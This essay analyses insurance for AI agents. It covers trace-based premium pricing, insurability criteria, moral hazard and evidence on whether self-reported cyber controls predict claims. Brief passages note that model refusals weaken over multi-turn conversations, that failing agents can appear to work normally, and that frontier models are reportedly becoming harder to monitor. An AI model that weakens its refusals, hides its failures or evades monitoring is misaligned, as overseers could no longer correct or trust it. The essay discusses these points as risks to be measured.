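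The 22% failure chance may be too high under the method's own settings. Xu and colleagues elsewhere define the worst actions as the worst fifth, which means two out of ten, but the example seems to use only the worst one. Averaging the worst two gives a trace score of about 0.18 and a failure chance of about 13%. That is below the 15% threshold for raising an alert in the example.

The last rule works out what the insurer would pay:

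L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here *p* is the chance of a loss, *S* is its size, *D* is the deductible, *C* is the policy limit, ρ is the share of the rest that the policyholder bears, and *v* is a discount factor for losses that would be hard to attribute to the agent. E[ ] means the average over possible loss sizes. Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance of a $500,000 loss, and the policy has a $100,000 deductible, a $300,000 limit and a 10% share for the retailer. If *v* is 0.8, the expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $300,000 = $4,320. Oddly, a retailer with poor logs would pay less, because it would have trouble proving its claims.

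The premium is the sum of the expected claim, a margin, and a charge for the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For the database job, with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324, or 42% of the stake. A sensible company would test the conversion on a copy first rather than pay that much to insure it.

Xu and colleagues would therefore use the same scores to decide when a person should step in, which is whenever this would reduce claims, on average, by at least as much as the intervention costs. They put the cost of a review by customer-service staff at $45. If 1% of refunds are fraudulent and a reviewer would catch them all, checking a $200 refund saves an average of $2, which is less than the review costs, but checking a $60,000 batch saves $600. A simple ban on payments without approval would stop both. But Xu's rule counts only the insurer's savings,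 so under a $2,000 deductible it would never stop a $1,500 mistake, however likely.

### Why the agent needs a defined role

Traces improve on a flat price per product only if customers of the same product have different expected claims. Xu and colleagues call the size of that difference Δ and prove that, with high probability, the improvement from using traces is at least

Δ − kB²F²√((d log n + log(1/η)) ÷ n)

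The second part is the error from learning on limited data. *B* is the largest possible claim, *F* is a bound on the size of the measurements, *k* is a constant and η is the chance that the guarantee fails. The important quantities are *n*, the number of past episodes, and *d*, the number of measurements needed to describe a trace. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes an insurer needs grows in proportion to *d* and to 1/Δ².

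A defined role, with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions, keeps *d* small. If the insurer records five features of each step and the refund agent takes at most ten steps, *d* is at most 50. An agent that may take 200 steps has a *d* of up to 1,000 and could need twenty times as many episodes. For a general-purpose agent that can browse, write code and send email, *d* has no obvious maximum, so Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers should not price such an agent this way.

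The theorem gives a sufficient number of episodes, but fewer may also be enough. Xu and colleagues accept that a general-purpose agent's losses might be predictable in principle. Their more practical argument is that claims adjusters and customers both have to know which activities the policy covers.

Defined roles would also help with rare disasters. One retailer would need 150 years to handle 15 million refund requests, but a thousand retailers with comparable agents would handle that many in eight weeks. By then the insurer would also have some real claims to study. But pooling this data works only if the agents are comparable, which depends partly on the controls that this approach was supposed to make less important. Limited permissions, for example, are the control known as least privilege. Xu and colleagues propose that customers disclose the agent's task, autonomy and transaction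 limits, and risk losing cover if they use it for something else. The insurer would still be relying on what customers told it.

### Whether the results are circular

Almost no insurance claims for AI agents exist, so Xu and colleagues tested their method on 25,000 synthetic episodes. A flat price per product missed the correct price by an average of $17,700, compared with $569 for the trace-based price.

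The correct price came from the simulation itself. For each episode, Xu and colleagues drew a hidden probability of failure, then generated the agent's actions from it with some random noise, so that riskier episodes contained riskier-looking actions. They defined the correct price as the hidden probability times the average loss for that type of task. The pricing method then estimated this price from the actions and the type of task. The test is therefore largely circular, and it supports only the uncontroversial point that an insurer should use traces if they reveal risk very well.

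Some of the benefit doesn't depend on traces. Xu and colleagues report that under flat pricing, low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode while financial firms get a subsidy of up to $55,000. These gaps result from charging everyone the average expected cost of full cover, which is $19,900 in their simulation. The expected cost is $75,200 for a financial task, $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work and $300 for documents. An insurer could remove most of this mispricing by asking on the proposal form what the agent is for.

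Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of programming tasks for AI agents, but assigned the customers and dollar losses by rule. When they set prices without one type of customer and then tested on that type, the average error fell from $4,067 to $271 for coding firms and from $6,080 to $1,890 for financial firms, which had only 41 traces. Because the same rules supplied the losses in both halves of the test, it shows only that the rules carry over between types of customer. It didn't test whether the premiums would cover actual claims. Xu and colleagues say the results compare pricing policies and are not final insurance rates.

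Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels without changes, but this is not fully independent support, because the review sheet already had the suggested labels filled in and people tend to leave such answers alone. The reviewed file records full endorsement of the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and at least partial endorsement in the rest. The audit also could not confirm the dollar amounts.

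Xu and colleagues' most useful test was predicting whether real coding agents would fail their tasks, because the outcomes were not set by a rule the researchers had written. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 5,000 traces, their model reached 0.637, below both a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls (0.676) and a simple model based on which tools the agent used (0.658). Xu and colleagues still prefer their own model because a claims adjuster can see why it gave a particular score.

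The trace score alone had an AUC of only 0.548. Xu and colleagues say they calibrated just two numbers to convert the trace score into a probability of failure, but that cannot explain the rise to 0.637, because AUC depends only on the order of the traces, and stretching or shifting a score leaves that order unchanged. The better model must be using other information from the traces. Even with that model, real behaviour predicted failure rather weakly, whereas in the synthetic data the rank correlation between estimated and true risk was 0.948.

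The refund agent might be even harder to price. In a small trial on customer-service tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the relationship could reverse. Agents sometimes failed because company policy stopped them from acting, so a trace with few actions could be a bad sign. An insurer that applied the coding formula to refunds could give discounts to the wrong retailers.

On the 1,000 real coding traces, reviewing the 18.8% of episodes that the rule picked out cut tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, by 72% to $3,069. Intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous tool interrupted 25.7% of episodes and left a tail loss of $5,018. Nobody actually stopped an agent, however. The calculation assumes how much loss a review prevents, and the same rules both chose the episodes and valued the losses. Accurate prices on their own left the tail loss unchanged, so an insurer that wants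 fewer disasters has to get somebody to intervene.

Accurate prices did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. With a moderate charge for extreme losses, premiums covered claims and costs in only 23.8% of runs. A much larger charge raised that to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. The insurer had no capital or reinsurance in these runs, so a real company would do better. But adding customers would not protect an insurer from a model failure that hit them all, as Xu and colleagues also show.

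### Changing models and private data

An agent that passes its tests in January may be running on a different model in February. Suppose the insurer retests every quarter, and the day after a test an update raises the refund agent's failure rate from 2 to 20 in 10,000. Over the next 25,000 requests, the agent makes 50 bad refunds and loses $15,000, more than the $8,600 annual premium. Xu and colleagues want major model upgrades to trigger a new assessment or a new premium. That seems workable, because rerunning automated tests is fairly cheap and the provider can report the model version. The agent's history is harder to replace. Xu and colleagues' theorem assumes that all the episodes come from the same process, and traces from last year's model may be of little use for predicting how this year's will behave.

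Tests can also differ from use even when the model stays the same. Trout and colleagues note that a system's refusals often hold against the first message and weaken by the tenth, so a test made of single messages will make it look safer than it is. And as with AIUC-1 certificates, the agent tested may not be the one in use. Live traces deal with both problems because they come from the agent customers are using. But traces don't label which refunds were mistakes. Somebody has to find the mistakes, and a successful fraud looks very much like an ordinary refund. Monitoring may also get harder, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

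Traces also contain names, addresses and anything else customers type into a chat. A retailer that sends all its traces to its insurer gives thieves another place to steal this data. The retailer could calculate the scores itself and send only those, but the insurer would then be relying on self-attestation again. Trout and colleagues suggest summary scores for tests and anonymised, aggregate data from model providers, and they want insurers to cut premiums for customers who give evaluators deeper access. The model provider is probably the best party to calculate the scores, since it already handles the messages and has less reason than the retailer to hide poor results.

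### Policies on sale in 2026

Several startups now sell some version of this. Harbor launched in October 2026 with $10 million from investors. It finds all of a company's agents and measures the risk of each one, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). It checks the agents' decisions against the company's own rules and blocks any that break them. It also measures an agent again whenever its model, tools or data change. Jesús Santos, a founder, said that assessing risk at a single point in time "seems useless". Harbor then insures the remaining risk.

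Remeasuring after every change is the right way to handle the problem of the February update, if Harbor can do it well. Blocking works only as well as the rules the customer has written, and the retailer that lost $60,000 to forged courier emails had no rule about tracking data. Like AIUC, Harbor argues that paying for losses gives an insurer a strong reason to measure carefully. Harbor wants to cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Its $10 million would cover one ordinary year of claims from the thousand retailers described earlier, so it would need backing from a larger insurer or a reinsurer to grow very far.

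Mount, a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, scans and red-teams a company's agents, helps fix the weaknesses it finds and insures the remaining risk. Another Y Combinator company, Klaimee, bases its price on a risk score for each agent and promises insurance, evaluation and a certificate within 24 hours. A day is long enough to run 15,000 automated tests but too short to learn much about rare disasters. AIUC also bases its prices on thousands of attempts to break a system, according to VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*.

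Certus comes closest to pricing by live behaviour. On Product Hunt, a site where startups present new products, its two founders propose premiums that rise and fall with an agent's actions, and cryptographic receipts that prove each action without revealing the model's inner workings. Certus already offers the receipts, risk scores and certificates, but the variable premiums are still only planned.

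## The case that insurers make weak regulators

An insurer could price the refund agent accurately and still leave the retailer no safer than it would have been without insurance. Under flat-rate insurance, the retailer loses its reason to keep the approval step. A discount for having the step only restores the incentive the retailer had before it was insured.

Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz coined the term "regulation thesis" for the belief that insurers reduce harm overall. They think its supporters badly overstate it. According to Trout, they do not count even a deductible as a way to make customers careful, because it is just the uninsured part of a loss.

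Trout replies that insurers can improve on having no insurance where firms already had too little reason to take care. Suppose the $500,000 loss falls on customers whose card details the agent leaks, and a human check on outgoing messages costs $8,000 a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of the leak. If the retailer owns only $100,000, bankruptcy caps its loss, so the check saves it at most $2,000 a year on average and it won't pay for one. An insurer covering the full $500,000 would expect to pay $10,000 a year more without the check, and would raise the premium to match. But a retailer with so little to lose probably won't buy the policy unless the law or a business partner requires it.

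### Three sceptical claims

Writers on AI insurance often run together three different claims:

1. Insurers cannot price agents at all, because they cannot estimate the losses.
2. Insurers can price agents, but not from the controls around each one.
3. Insurers can price agents, but the price will not make anyone's agent safer.

A profitable market in agent insurance would refute the claim that insurers cannot price agents, but not the other two claims. Cyber insurance is roughly in that position. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that cyber insurers control their total losses with crude measures such as company size and sector. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, accept that such measures may keep insurers solvent, but object that when premiums are based on revenue and industry, companies learn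 that spending on safety won't lower their bills.

### Berliner's criteria

The claim that insurers cannot price agents usually rests on nine criteria from the actuary Baruch Berliner, which insurers have applied to new risks for more than forty years. Five of the criteria are actuarial, two concern the market and two concern society.

| Criterion | What an insurable risk needs | The refund agent |
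|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that the customer neither causes on purpose nor foresees | Mostly fine, though fraudsters choose when to strike |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that the insurer could survive | A policy limit caps one retailer's claim, but not a failure at all of them |
| Average loss | Typical losses of moderate size | $300 for a wrong refund, $500,000 for the rare disaster |
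| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Plenty of small mistakes, very few disasters |
| Information asymmetry | An insurer that knows nearly as much as the customer | The insurer cannot see the approval step |
| Adequate premium | A price that covers costs and that customers will pay | Depends on the charge for disasters |
| Cover limits | Limits high enough to be useful | A $10,000 limit would be nearly worthless |
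| Public policy | Cover that does not encourage harmful conduct | Ransom payments are a problem |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that the law allows | Some places forbid insurance against fines |

The Geneva Association (2025) applied the criteria to generative AI, which includes text-only chatbots. It singled out excessive maximum losses, large average losses and information asymmetry. CSIS, reporting the same assessment, lists three outright failures but replaces average loss with loss frequency. CSIS also counts five more criteria under strain in its executive summary but all six of the others in its key judgments, so its tally is a poor guide to what the Geneva Association found.

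The exact count matters less than which losses an insurer agrees to cover. The Actuary Magazine's *AI Insurability* argues that generative AI losses are hard to predict because they can come from unique and unforeseen interactions. That is a good reason to doubt any price for a rare disaster, but a much weaker reason to doubt a price for twenty wrong refunds a year, which an insurer can count. Insurers can also make a risk fit the criteria by capping what they pay and excluding what they cannot estimate. The Geneva Association's most severe rating is a violation of insurability "under traditional insurance models", which does not rule out other arrangements.

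Trout looked at how insurers had priced nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism. Insurers did fairly well when they knew they were covering a danger, even a very uncertain one, and badly when they had never thought about it. For instance, life insurers had allowed for pandemics, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen the long Covid lockdowns. The claim that insurers cannot set a price therefore looks too strong for ordinary losses caused by agents. It is more persuasive for disasters. Even Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI catastrophes above $50 billion.

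### Finding out which precautions work

An insurer has to know which controls prevent losses to price an agent's risk from its controls. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market. The underwriters gave discounts for generally good security but could not say what any single control was worth. One of them said, "It is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs."

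Insurers had done little to find out. One had closed a subsidiary that researched losses in the early 2000s, and Woods and Moore knew of nothing similar since. In a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, only 15% said events like the WannaCry ransomware outbreak had affected underwriting even moderately. Pain and Romanosky (2026) wrote in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that insurers still struggle to tell customers apart by their cyber risk. Romanosky is also one of Trout's co-authors on the agent proposal, so the two camps agree about a good deal.

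Even an insurer's own claims files may not show which safeguards were in place. Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the lawyers insurers supply to oversee investigations sometimes don't want this recorded, in case a plaintiff gets hold of the file.

Agents will cause the same difficulty if companies hide an agent's failures or never notice them, and both seem likely. The law rarely requires companies to report AI incidents, and Trout and colleagues warn that a failing agent often appears to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

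Trout gives the best reply, which is that insurers can generate their own data through tests. An insurer could run the refund agent 10,000 times with its fraud filter on and 10,000 times with it off, which would be infeasible with a customer's whole computer network. The difference would show how much the filter helps against today's frauds, but not how many frauds to expect or whether the filter will still work once fraudsters have studied it.

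The shortage of data is therefore a stronger objection for attacks than for accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff grant that accidents could in theory be easier to predict, but they expect AI to change too fast for this to help outside narrow, established uses. They want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to do so. They admit that regulators would have much the same trouble deciding which safeguards to require. Compulsory incident reports would help insurers too, so this part of their proposal does not really compete with underwriting.

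### What an insurer gains from prevention

An insurer that knows which precautions work may still have little reason to press for them. Ben-Shahar and Logue's point that an insurer keeps whatever it saves after selling a policy holds only until renewal. Suppose a free change of settings halves the retailer's expected loss, from $10,000 to $5,000. The insurer keeps the extra $5,000 for the year. At renewal, rivals offer the retailer a premium of $7,700 instead of $15,400. Matching that price cuts the 35% of the premium that covers the insurer's expenses and profit from $5,400 to $2,700 a year. After two renewals the insurer has lost $5,400, more than the $5,000 it gained, and would have been better off leaving the settings alone and continuing to charge $15,400.

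This calculation leaves out two benefits to insurers. Trout notes that lower premiums attract new customers and that steadier losses let an insurer hold less capital. But the insurer would still need twice as many customers to earn the same margin. Cheap testing may make the problem worse, because a rival that can test the improved agent will quickly match the lower price.

Trout also replies that a premium can reduce harm even if the insurer knows nothing about controls, because companies will use risky systems less if the price rises with use. The effect on the refund agent would be tiny. A premium of $8,600 spread over 100,000 requests is less than nine cents a request, surely far less than a clerk would cost. The premium also gives the retailer no reason to limit each refund.

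A discount for a control may also reward companies that would have had the control anyway. Woods and Moore compare giving the discount credit for the control to saying that cinemas promote higher education by selling students cheap tickets. They argue that a sensible company will already have any control that is worth its cost, because insurance covers only some of the company's losses. Their argument leaves out companies that misjudge the danger, and AI agents are new enough that many companies probably do. It also leaves out a control's benefit to others. Woods and Moore acknowledge that this benefit could justify a larger discount, but none of the underwriters they interviewed mentioned it.

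### Research, brokers and a common floor

Safety research often benefits an insurer's rivals as much as the insurer that paid for it. Suppose a $300,000 study of refund fraud would save $1,000 a year at each of a thousand retailers, or $1 million in the first year. An insurer that covers a fifth of the retailers would get only $200,000 of those savings, and if rivals copy the findings and prices fall at renewal, it may never recover the other $100,000 it spent on the study. An insurer with more than 30% of the market could justify funding the study alone, and smaller insurers could split the cost.

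Insurers do sometimes share such work. Several large cyber insurers formed a company in 2021 to pool their data, and American competition law has exemptions for pooling losses. Trout and colleagues think sharing will be easier for agent risks, because loss data loses its value within months and a list of false answers does not help hackers or identify customers. But that also makes the data less worth collecting, so insurers may be more willing to share research but less willing to pay for it.

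Competition also discourages insurers from setting strict terms. Woods and Moore describe brokers steering applicants to the insurers that asked the fewest questions. A broker's commission is usually a percentage of the premium, so the broker gains more from wide cover with few conditions than from a low price with strict ones. Careful companies ought to prefer strict insurers, whose customers should make fewer claims, but their brokers have little reason to spend time finding one. An insurer of AI agents that requires a week of tests will lose business to one that asks only for a signature, unless customers want the test results for another purpose, such as reassuring their own clients.

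Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and industry bodies to address this weakness by requiring a common minimum set of safeguards. Competition law restricts what rival insurers can agree among themselves, so an outside body has to coordinate them. Cyber insurers pass about half their premiums on to reinsurers, so they would find it hard to ignore a reinsurer that refused to back policies without certain safeguards. For AI agents, the minimum might include least-privilege access to tools and data.

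This is a sensible answer, and the card companies provide a precedent. They jointly wrote a security standard for shops that take card payments, and can cut off a shop that ignores it. Yet Woods and Moore report that investigators of nearly every big theft of card data have found afterwards that the victim was breaking the rules. Companies learned that complying might not protect them from penalties, so they had less reason to spend money on it. Insurers have less leverage than the card companies, because a retailer can choose to go uninsured.

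Reinsurers also have to want the floor. Trout and colleagues say reinsurers chose the lax underwriting behind past price swings. If so, cyber reinsurers already had much of the power they needed but used it late. With agent insurance, they would have to act before losses occur, while they too are competing for business in a growing market.

### Criminals whose victims have insurance

Moral hazard ordinarily means that insurance makes the policyholder careless. In third-party moral hazard, insurance changes the behaviour of someone else, who knows or guesses that an insurer will pay. Trout's clearest example is kidnap insurance, which may make its holders more attractive targets because kidnappers can expect a bigger ransom. Some anecdotal evidence suggests that kidnappings fell where governments banned the insurance. A milder example is a garage that charges more for a repair when the customer's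 insurer is paying.

Insurance can make ransomware more profitable, as it can kidnapping, by letting victims pay larger ransoms. If thieves steal the refund agent's customer files and demand $300,000 to keep them private, a retailer with $100,000 in the bank cannot pay unless it has insurance, such as a $500,000 policy that covers ransoms. An insurer that has priced the policy correctly loses no money when the crime becomes more profitable.

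Agents will create the problem wherever a crime depends on the victim choosing to pay. Refund fraud is different because the fraudster has the money before anyone looks at the insurance policy. Insurance can still make the retailer less careful about preventing fraud, but this is ordinary moral hazard.

Insurers can limit third-party moral hazard to some extent. Trout reports that kidnap insurers have made serious efforts to do so in the main markets where the cover is legal. An insurer of AI agents could cover lawyers and repairs but not ransoms, though customers might then prefer a rival that covers ransoms too. Trout and colleagues write that "insurance cannot replace law enforcement" and that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse of AI.

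Crime also weakens the link between an insurer's losses and society's. If the retailer installs a better fraud filter, fraudsters may move to another shop. The retailer deserves its discount because its own expected loss has fallen, but total fraud may be unchanged.

### Fewer lawsuits or fewer accidents

An insurer that covers lawsuits can cut its costs by preventing harm or by making the harm harder to prove. Trout calls the second the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail. Trout cites a study in which the sociologist and legal scholar Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid being sued, and did less to make workplaces fairer. In cyber insurance, lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, which then has trouble learning from the attack.

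Agents give this problem a new form because their logs are such good evidence. An insurer that pays for a retailer's own losses wants a full log so it can check the claim and help prevent the next loss. If customers sue over leaked card details, the same log could prove that the retailer ignored warnings, so an insurer defending that lawsuit might prefer a retailer that keeps fewer records.

Trout proposes changing the law. When victims must prove negligence, insurers benefit when evidence of it is hidden. Under no-fault liability, victims need only show that the agent caused the harm, so insurers gain less from legal manoeuvres and more from prevention. Disclosure rules would help counter the remaining temptation to hide the incident itself. An underwriting standard can require logs, but it cannot make these legal changes.

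### Small policies

Trout's own theory predicts much less benefit from the kind of insurance that agent startups now sell, which covers small risks and faulty products, than from insurance against catastrophes, because customers already punish bad products by going elsewhere. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance in which cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for catastrophes such as oil spills seems to have made them safer. People in the industry also told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. For these reasons, Trout prefers a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few large AI developers against catastrophes, which is very different from covering a retailer up to $500,000.

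Automatic monitoring might make small policies worth an insurer's attention. In an American study that Trout reports, drivers who let their insurers monitor them for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with and became 30% safer still. Agents already produce logs, so monitoring them could be just as cheap. But while a monitored driver knows to brake more gently, a retailer whose agent gets a poor score has to work out what to change, and its insurer may not know either.

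## Whether self-reported security controls predict cyber losses

The underwriters whom Woods and Moore interviewed could not say what any single control was worth. In 2023 and again in 2025, Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, compared its clients' answers to a long security questionnaire with their claims. Firms that reported good controls generally had fewer claims. It is much less clear whether the controls caused the difference, or how much an insurer should reduce the premium for any one control.

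### Matching answers to claims

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* is based on the Cyber Self-Assessment, a form with hundreds of questions. The analysts kept the questions about nine kinds of control that should make a successful attack less likely, and dropped controls such as backups, which mainly make an attack less costly. They converted every answer to a yes or a no. On one question about devices, for instance, only firms that picked the range from 75% to 100% counted as a yes.

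Then they looked for firms that had made a cyber claim between November 2020 and November 2021, or had notified their insurer of an event that caused no insured loss. For each question they calculated

signal strength = claim rate of firms answering no ÷ claim rate of firms answering yes

A signal strength of 1 means the answer doesn't help predict claims. At 2, firms without the control had claims twice as often as firms with it.

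Hardening, which means replacing a system's weak default settings with secure ones, had by far the highest signal strength, at 5.58. Firms had to say whether their software enforces those settings and reapplies them. Software for managing administrator rights on employees' own computers, the closest item in the study to least privilege, was second at 2.92. Advanced endpoint security, which watches laptops and servers for signs of attack, scored 2.23. Well-run monitoring and fast patching (installing a software maker's security fixes) scored within a few hundredths of that.

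Multi-factor authentication (MFA) was a surprisingly weak predictor of fewer claims when each use was measured separately. Requiring it for remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25, compared with 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive data. A figure below 1 means that firms with the control had more claims, almost a fifth more in these two cases, though Marsh McLennan treats this as no discernible effect. Firms that reported using MFA in all three places had about 31% fewer claims, a group signal strength of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA has to cover the whole organisation to be of much use.

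That advice is sensible, but the three questions are weak evidence for it. The one about sensitive data begins "In addition to the capabilities listed above", so a firm that read it literally could answer yes only if it had all three kinds of MFA. The firms answering yes to that question would then be the same firms that answered yes to everything, yet they seem to have more claims than other firms on one measure and fewer on the other. Perhaps many firms ignored the opening words, or perhaps the 1.44 compares firms with full MFA to firms with none. In the second case, firms with partial MFA had the fewest claims, which is the opposite of Marsh McLennan's lesson.

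### What a yes is worth

Signal strength compares firms that answer yes with firms that answer no. To set a discount, an insurer has to compare the firms that answer yes with its average customer, and that depends on how common the control is. In Marsh McLennan's data, 96% of firms reported hardening, and 9.6% of all firms had a claim or a notice. If *y* is the claim rate of the hardened firms, then

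0.96*y* + 0.04 × 5.58*y* = 9.6%

which gives *y* = 8.1%. A yes therefore puts a firm only about 15% below the average. Only 35% of firms managed administrator rights, and the same calculation gives them a claim rate of 4.3%, or about 56% below the average.

| Control | Firms answering yes | Signal strength | Claim rate if yes | Claim rate if no | A yes against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
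| Hardening | 96% | 5.58 | 8.1% | 45.3% | 15% below |
| Managed administrator rights | 35% | 2.92 | 4.3% | 12.5% | 56% below |
| Advanced endpoint security | 82% | 2.23 | 7.9% | 17.5% | 18% below |
| Patching high-severity flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 | 5.0% | 11.0% | 47% below |
| Yearly phishing tests on staff | 89% | 1.76 | 8.9% | 15.6% | 8% below |

Suppose the average customer pays $10,000 and premiums follow claim rates. A hardened firm would pay $8,450, and a firm that manages administrator rights would pay $4,450. A firm without hardening would have to pay $47,200, which few would accept. The hardening question is therefore useful mainly for deciding whom to refuse. An insurer that refuses the 4% of firms without hardening lowers its average claim rate from 9.6% to 8.1%, but its remaining customers all give the same answer, so the question no longer affects prices. The question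 about administrator rights still separates the third of customers who would pay less from the two-thirds who would pay more.

The 5.58 ratio also rests on very few firms. Marsh McLennan did not publish its sample size. If the sample had 1,000 firms, 40 would have answered no and about 18 of those would have had claims, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7 to 8.3. If it had only 200 firms, eight would have answered no, and one claim more or fewer would change the ratio by about 1.5. Hardening would still look important in a sample of 1,000, but an insurer could not use the ratio to set a precise surcharge.

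Signal strength alone isn't enough to set a premium, because Marsh McLennan counted every claim or notice equally, whether it cost the insurer nothing or a million dollars. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that the average ransomware claim at the cyber insurer At-Bay in 2025 was $508,000, compared with $221,000 for claims of all kinds. A control that stops ransomware therefore saves the insurer more than one that stops an equal number of smaller incidents.

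Combining several answers is also difficult. The formula that Trout and colleagues propose for agents adjusts the premium for safeguards by multiplication, but Marsh McLennan warns that its own figures can't be multiplied because firms with one control tend to have others. If an insurer multiplied the discounts for hardening, managed rights, endpoint security, a monitoring centre and weekly patching, a firm that reported all five would pay a premium of about $1,400. If the five answers mostly show that the firm has a competent security team, the right premium is much nearer the $4,450 it would pay if it reported only managed rights.

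Even the average claim rate may not apply to other insurers. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) puts the cyber insurer Coalition's 2025 claims rate at 1.54%. Marsh McLennan's 9.6% includes notices that led to no payment and comes from a bad period for ransomware. Its clients are also probably larger than Coalition's. An insurer of small retailers would have to check whether the same controls matter as much for those businesses.

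### Asking how well instead of whether

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports a new comparison of self-reported controls and claims. It covered thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Each additional 25% of a firm's workstations and laptops with endpoint detection and response (EDR), a more advanced kind of endpoint security, was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those steps compound, a firm with EDR on every machine would have about a third fewer breaches than a firm with none (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Phishing-resistant MFA, which a fake login page cannot fool, was associated with 9% fewer breaches than other MFA. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious cyber event.

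Marsh McLennan had to ask about the quality of controls because nearly all firms now had them. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that EDR adoption rose from 82% to 91% in two years, while the share of firms with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. MFA adoption was approaching 90 to 100%. If 95% of firms have MFA and its signal strength is still 1.44, a firm that reports having MFA has about 2% less risk than the average firm, which is worth $200 on a $10,000 premium.

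A question about phishing-resistant MFA would separate firms a little better. If half of firms had it, a 9% difference in claims would justify premiums of about $9,530 for them and $10,470 for everyone else. That discount is reasonable but might not pay for new security keys for the whole staff. EDR coverage offers more scope for separating firms, since it can range from 0 to 100%.

The better questions are also harder to answer. Marsh McLennan found that it matters whether EDR blocks attacks or only raises an alarm, whether the monitoring centre works around the clock, and whether staff training includes realistic fake emails. A risk manager probably knows that the firm has EDR but may well have to guess whether it is on 70% or 90% of the laptops.

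The 2025 results don't settle how strongly hardening predicts cyber losses. Marsh McLennan's website lists it as one of four controls that rank above response planning, but the company left it out of the ranking in its original press release. Neither version gives a new signal strength for hardening.

### Size, industry and competence

Marsh McLennan's 2023 figures compare firms that chose a control with firms that did not, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. The analysts did not adjust for size, industry or other controls. For example, only 16% of educational institutions managed administrator rights, and 18.8% had a claim or notice, about twice the overall rate. If schools and universities made up a fifth of the sample (an invented share) and managing administrator rights had no effect, the control would still get a signal strength of about 1.23, because educational institutions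 would be overrepresented among the firms answering no. That is far below the 2.92 that Marsh McLennan found, but almost the same as the 1.25 for MFA on remote logins.

A company's size may predict its cyber losses better than its industry does. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies of security controls and real-world outcomes, 11 by companies and seven by academics. In one academic study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domain names a company managed explained 71% of the variation in criminal abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue was the best predictor of cyber claims. Insurers already know an applicant's revenue, so a control is useful for pricing only if it improves on the prediction they can make from revenue.

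Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj (2025), in *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*, used two government surveys from 2021 covering 8,377 Canadian firms and adjusted for dozens of characteristics at once. Large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely than small ones to report a cyber incident, and several industries, including manufacturing and mining, were riskier than professional services. None of the individual security measures, which included email security, network security, anti-malware software and access controls, made a statistically significant difference.

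Testing controls one at a time attributes to each control the effects of whatever usually comes with it. Testing them all together can miss real effects, because if firms buy security measures in bundles, it is hard to separate the effect of each measure, and the model may show no effect for any of them. The Canadian incidents also ranged from nuisances to disasters, and few would have led to an insurance claim. Adjusting for other controls would probably shrink most of Marsh McLennan's figures, but the Canadian survey doesn't show that the associations would disappear.

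Marsh McLennan's own results also suggest that the controls are partly signs of a well-run firm. Patching high-severity software flaws within a week had a signal strength of 2.19, against only 1.57 for patching critical flaws that fast, even though critical flaws are more severe. Slightly more than half of firms aimed to patch critical flaws within a week, and fewer than a quarter aimed to do so for high-severity ones. A firm that gets to the less urgent repairs that quickly probably has plenty of capable staff.

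Woods and Seymour found a similar puzzle in a study of ransomware victims, where 69% of those with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't restore encrypted files, so the most likely explanation is that firms with MFA were better prepared in general.

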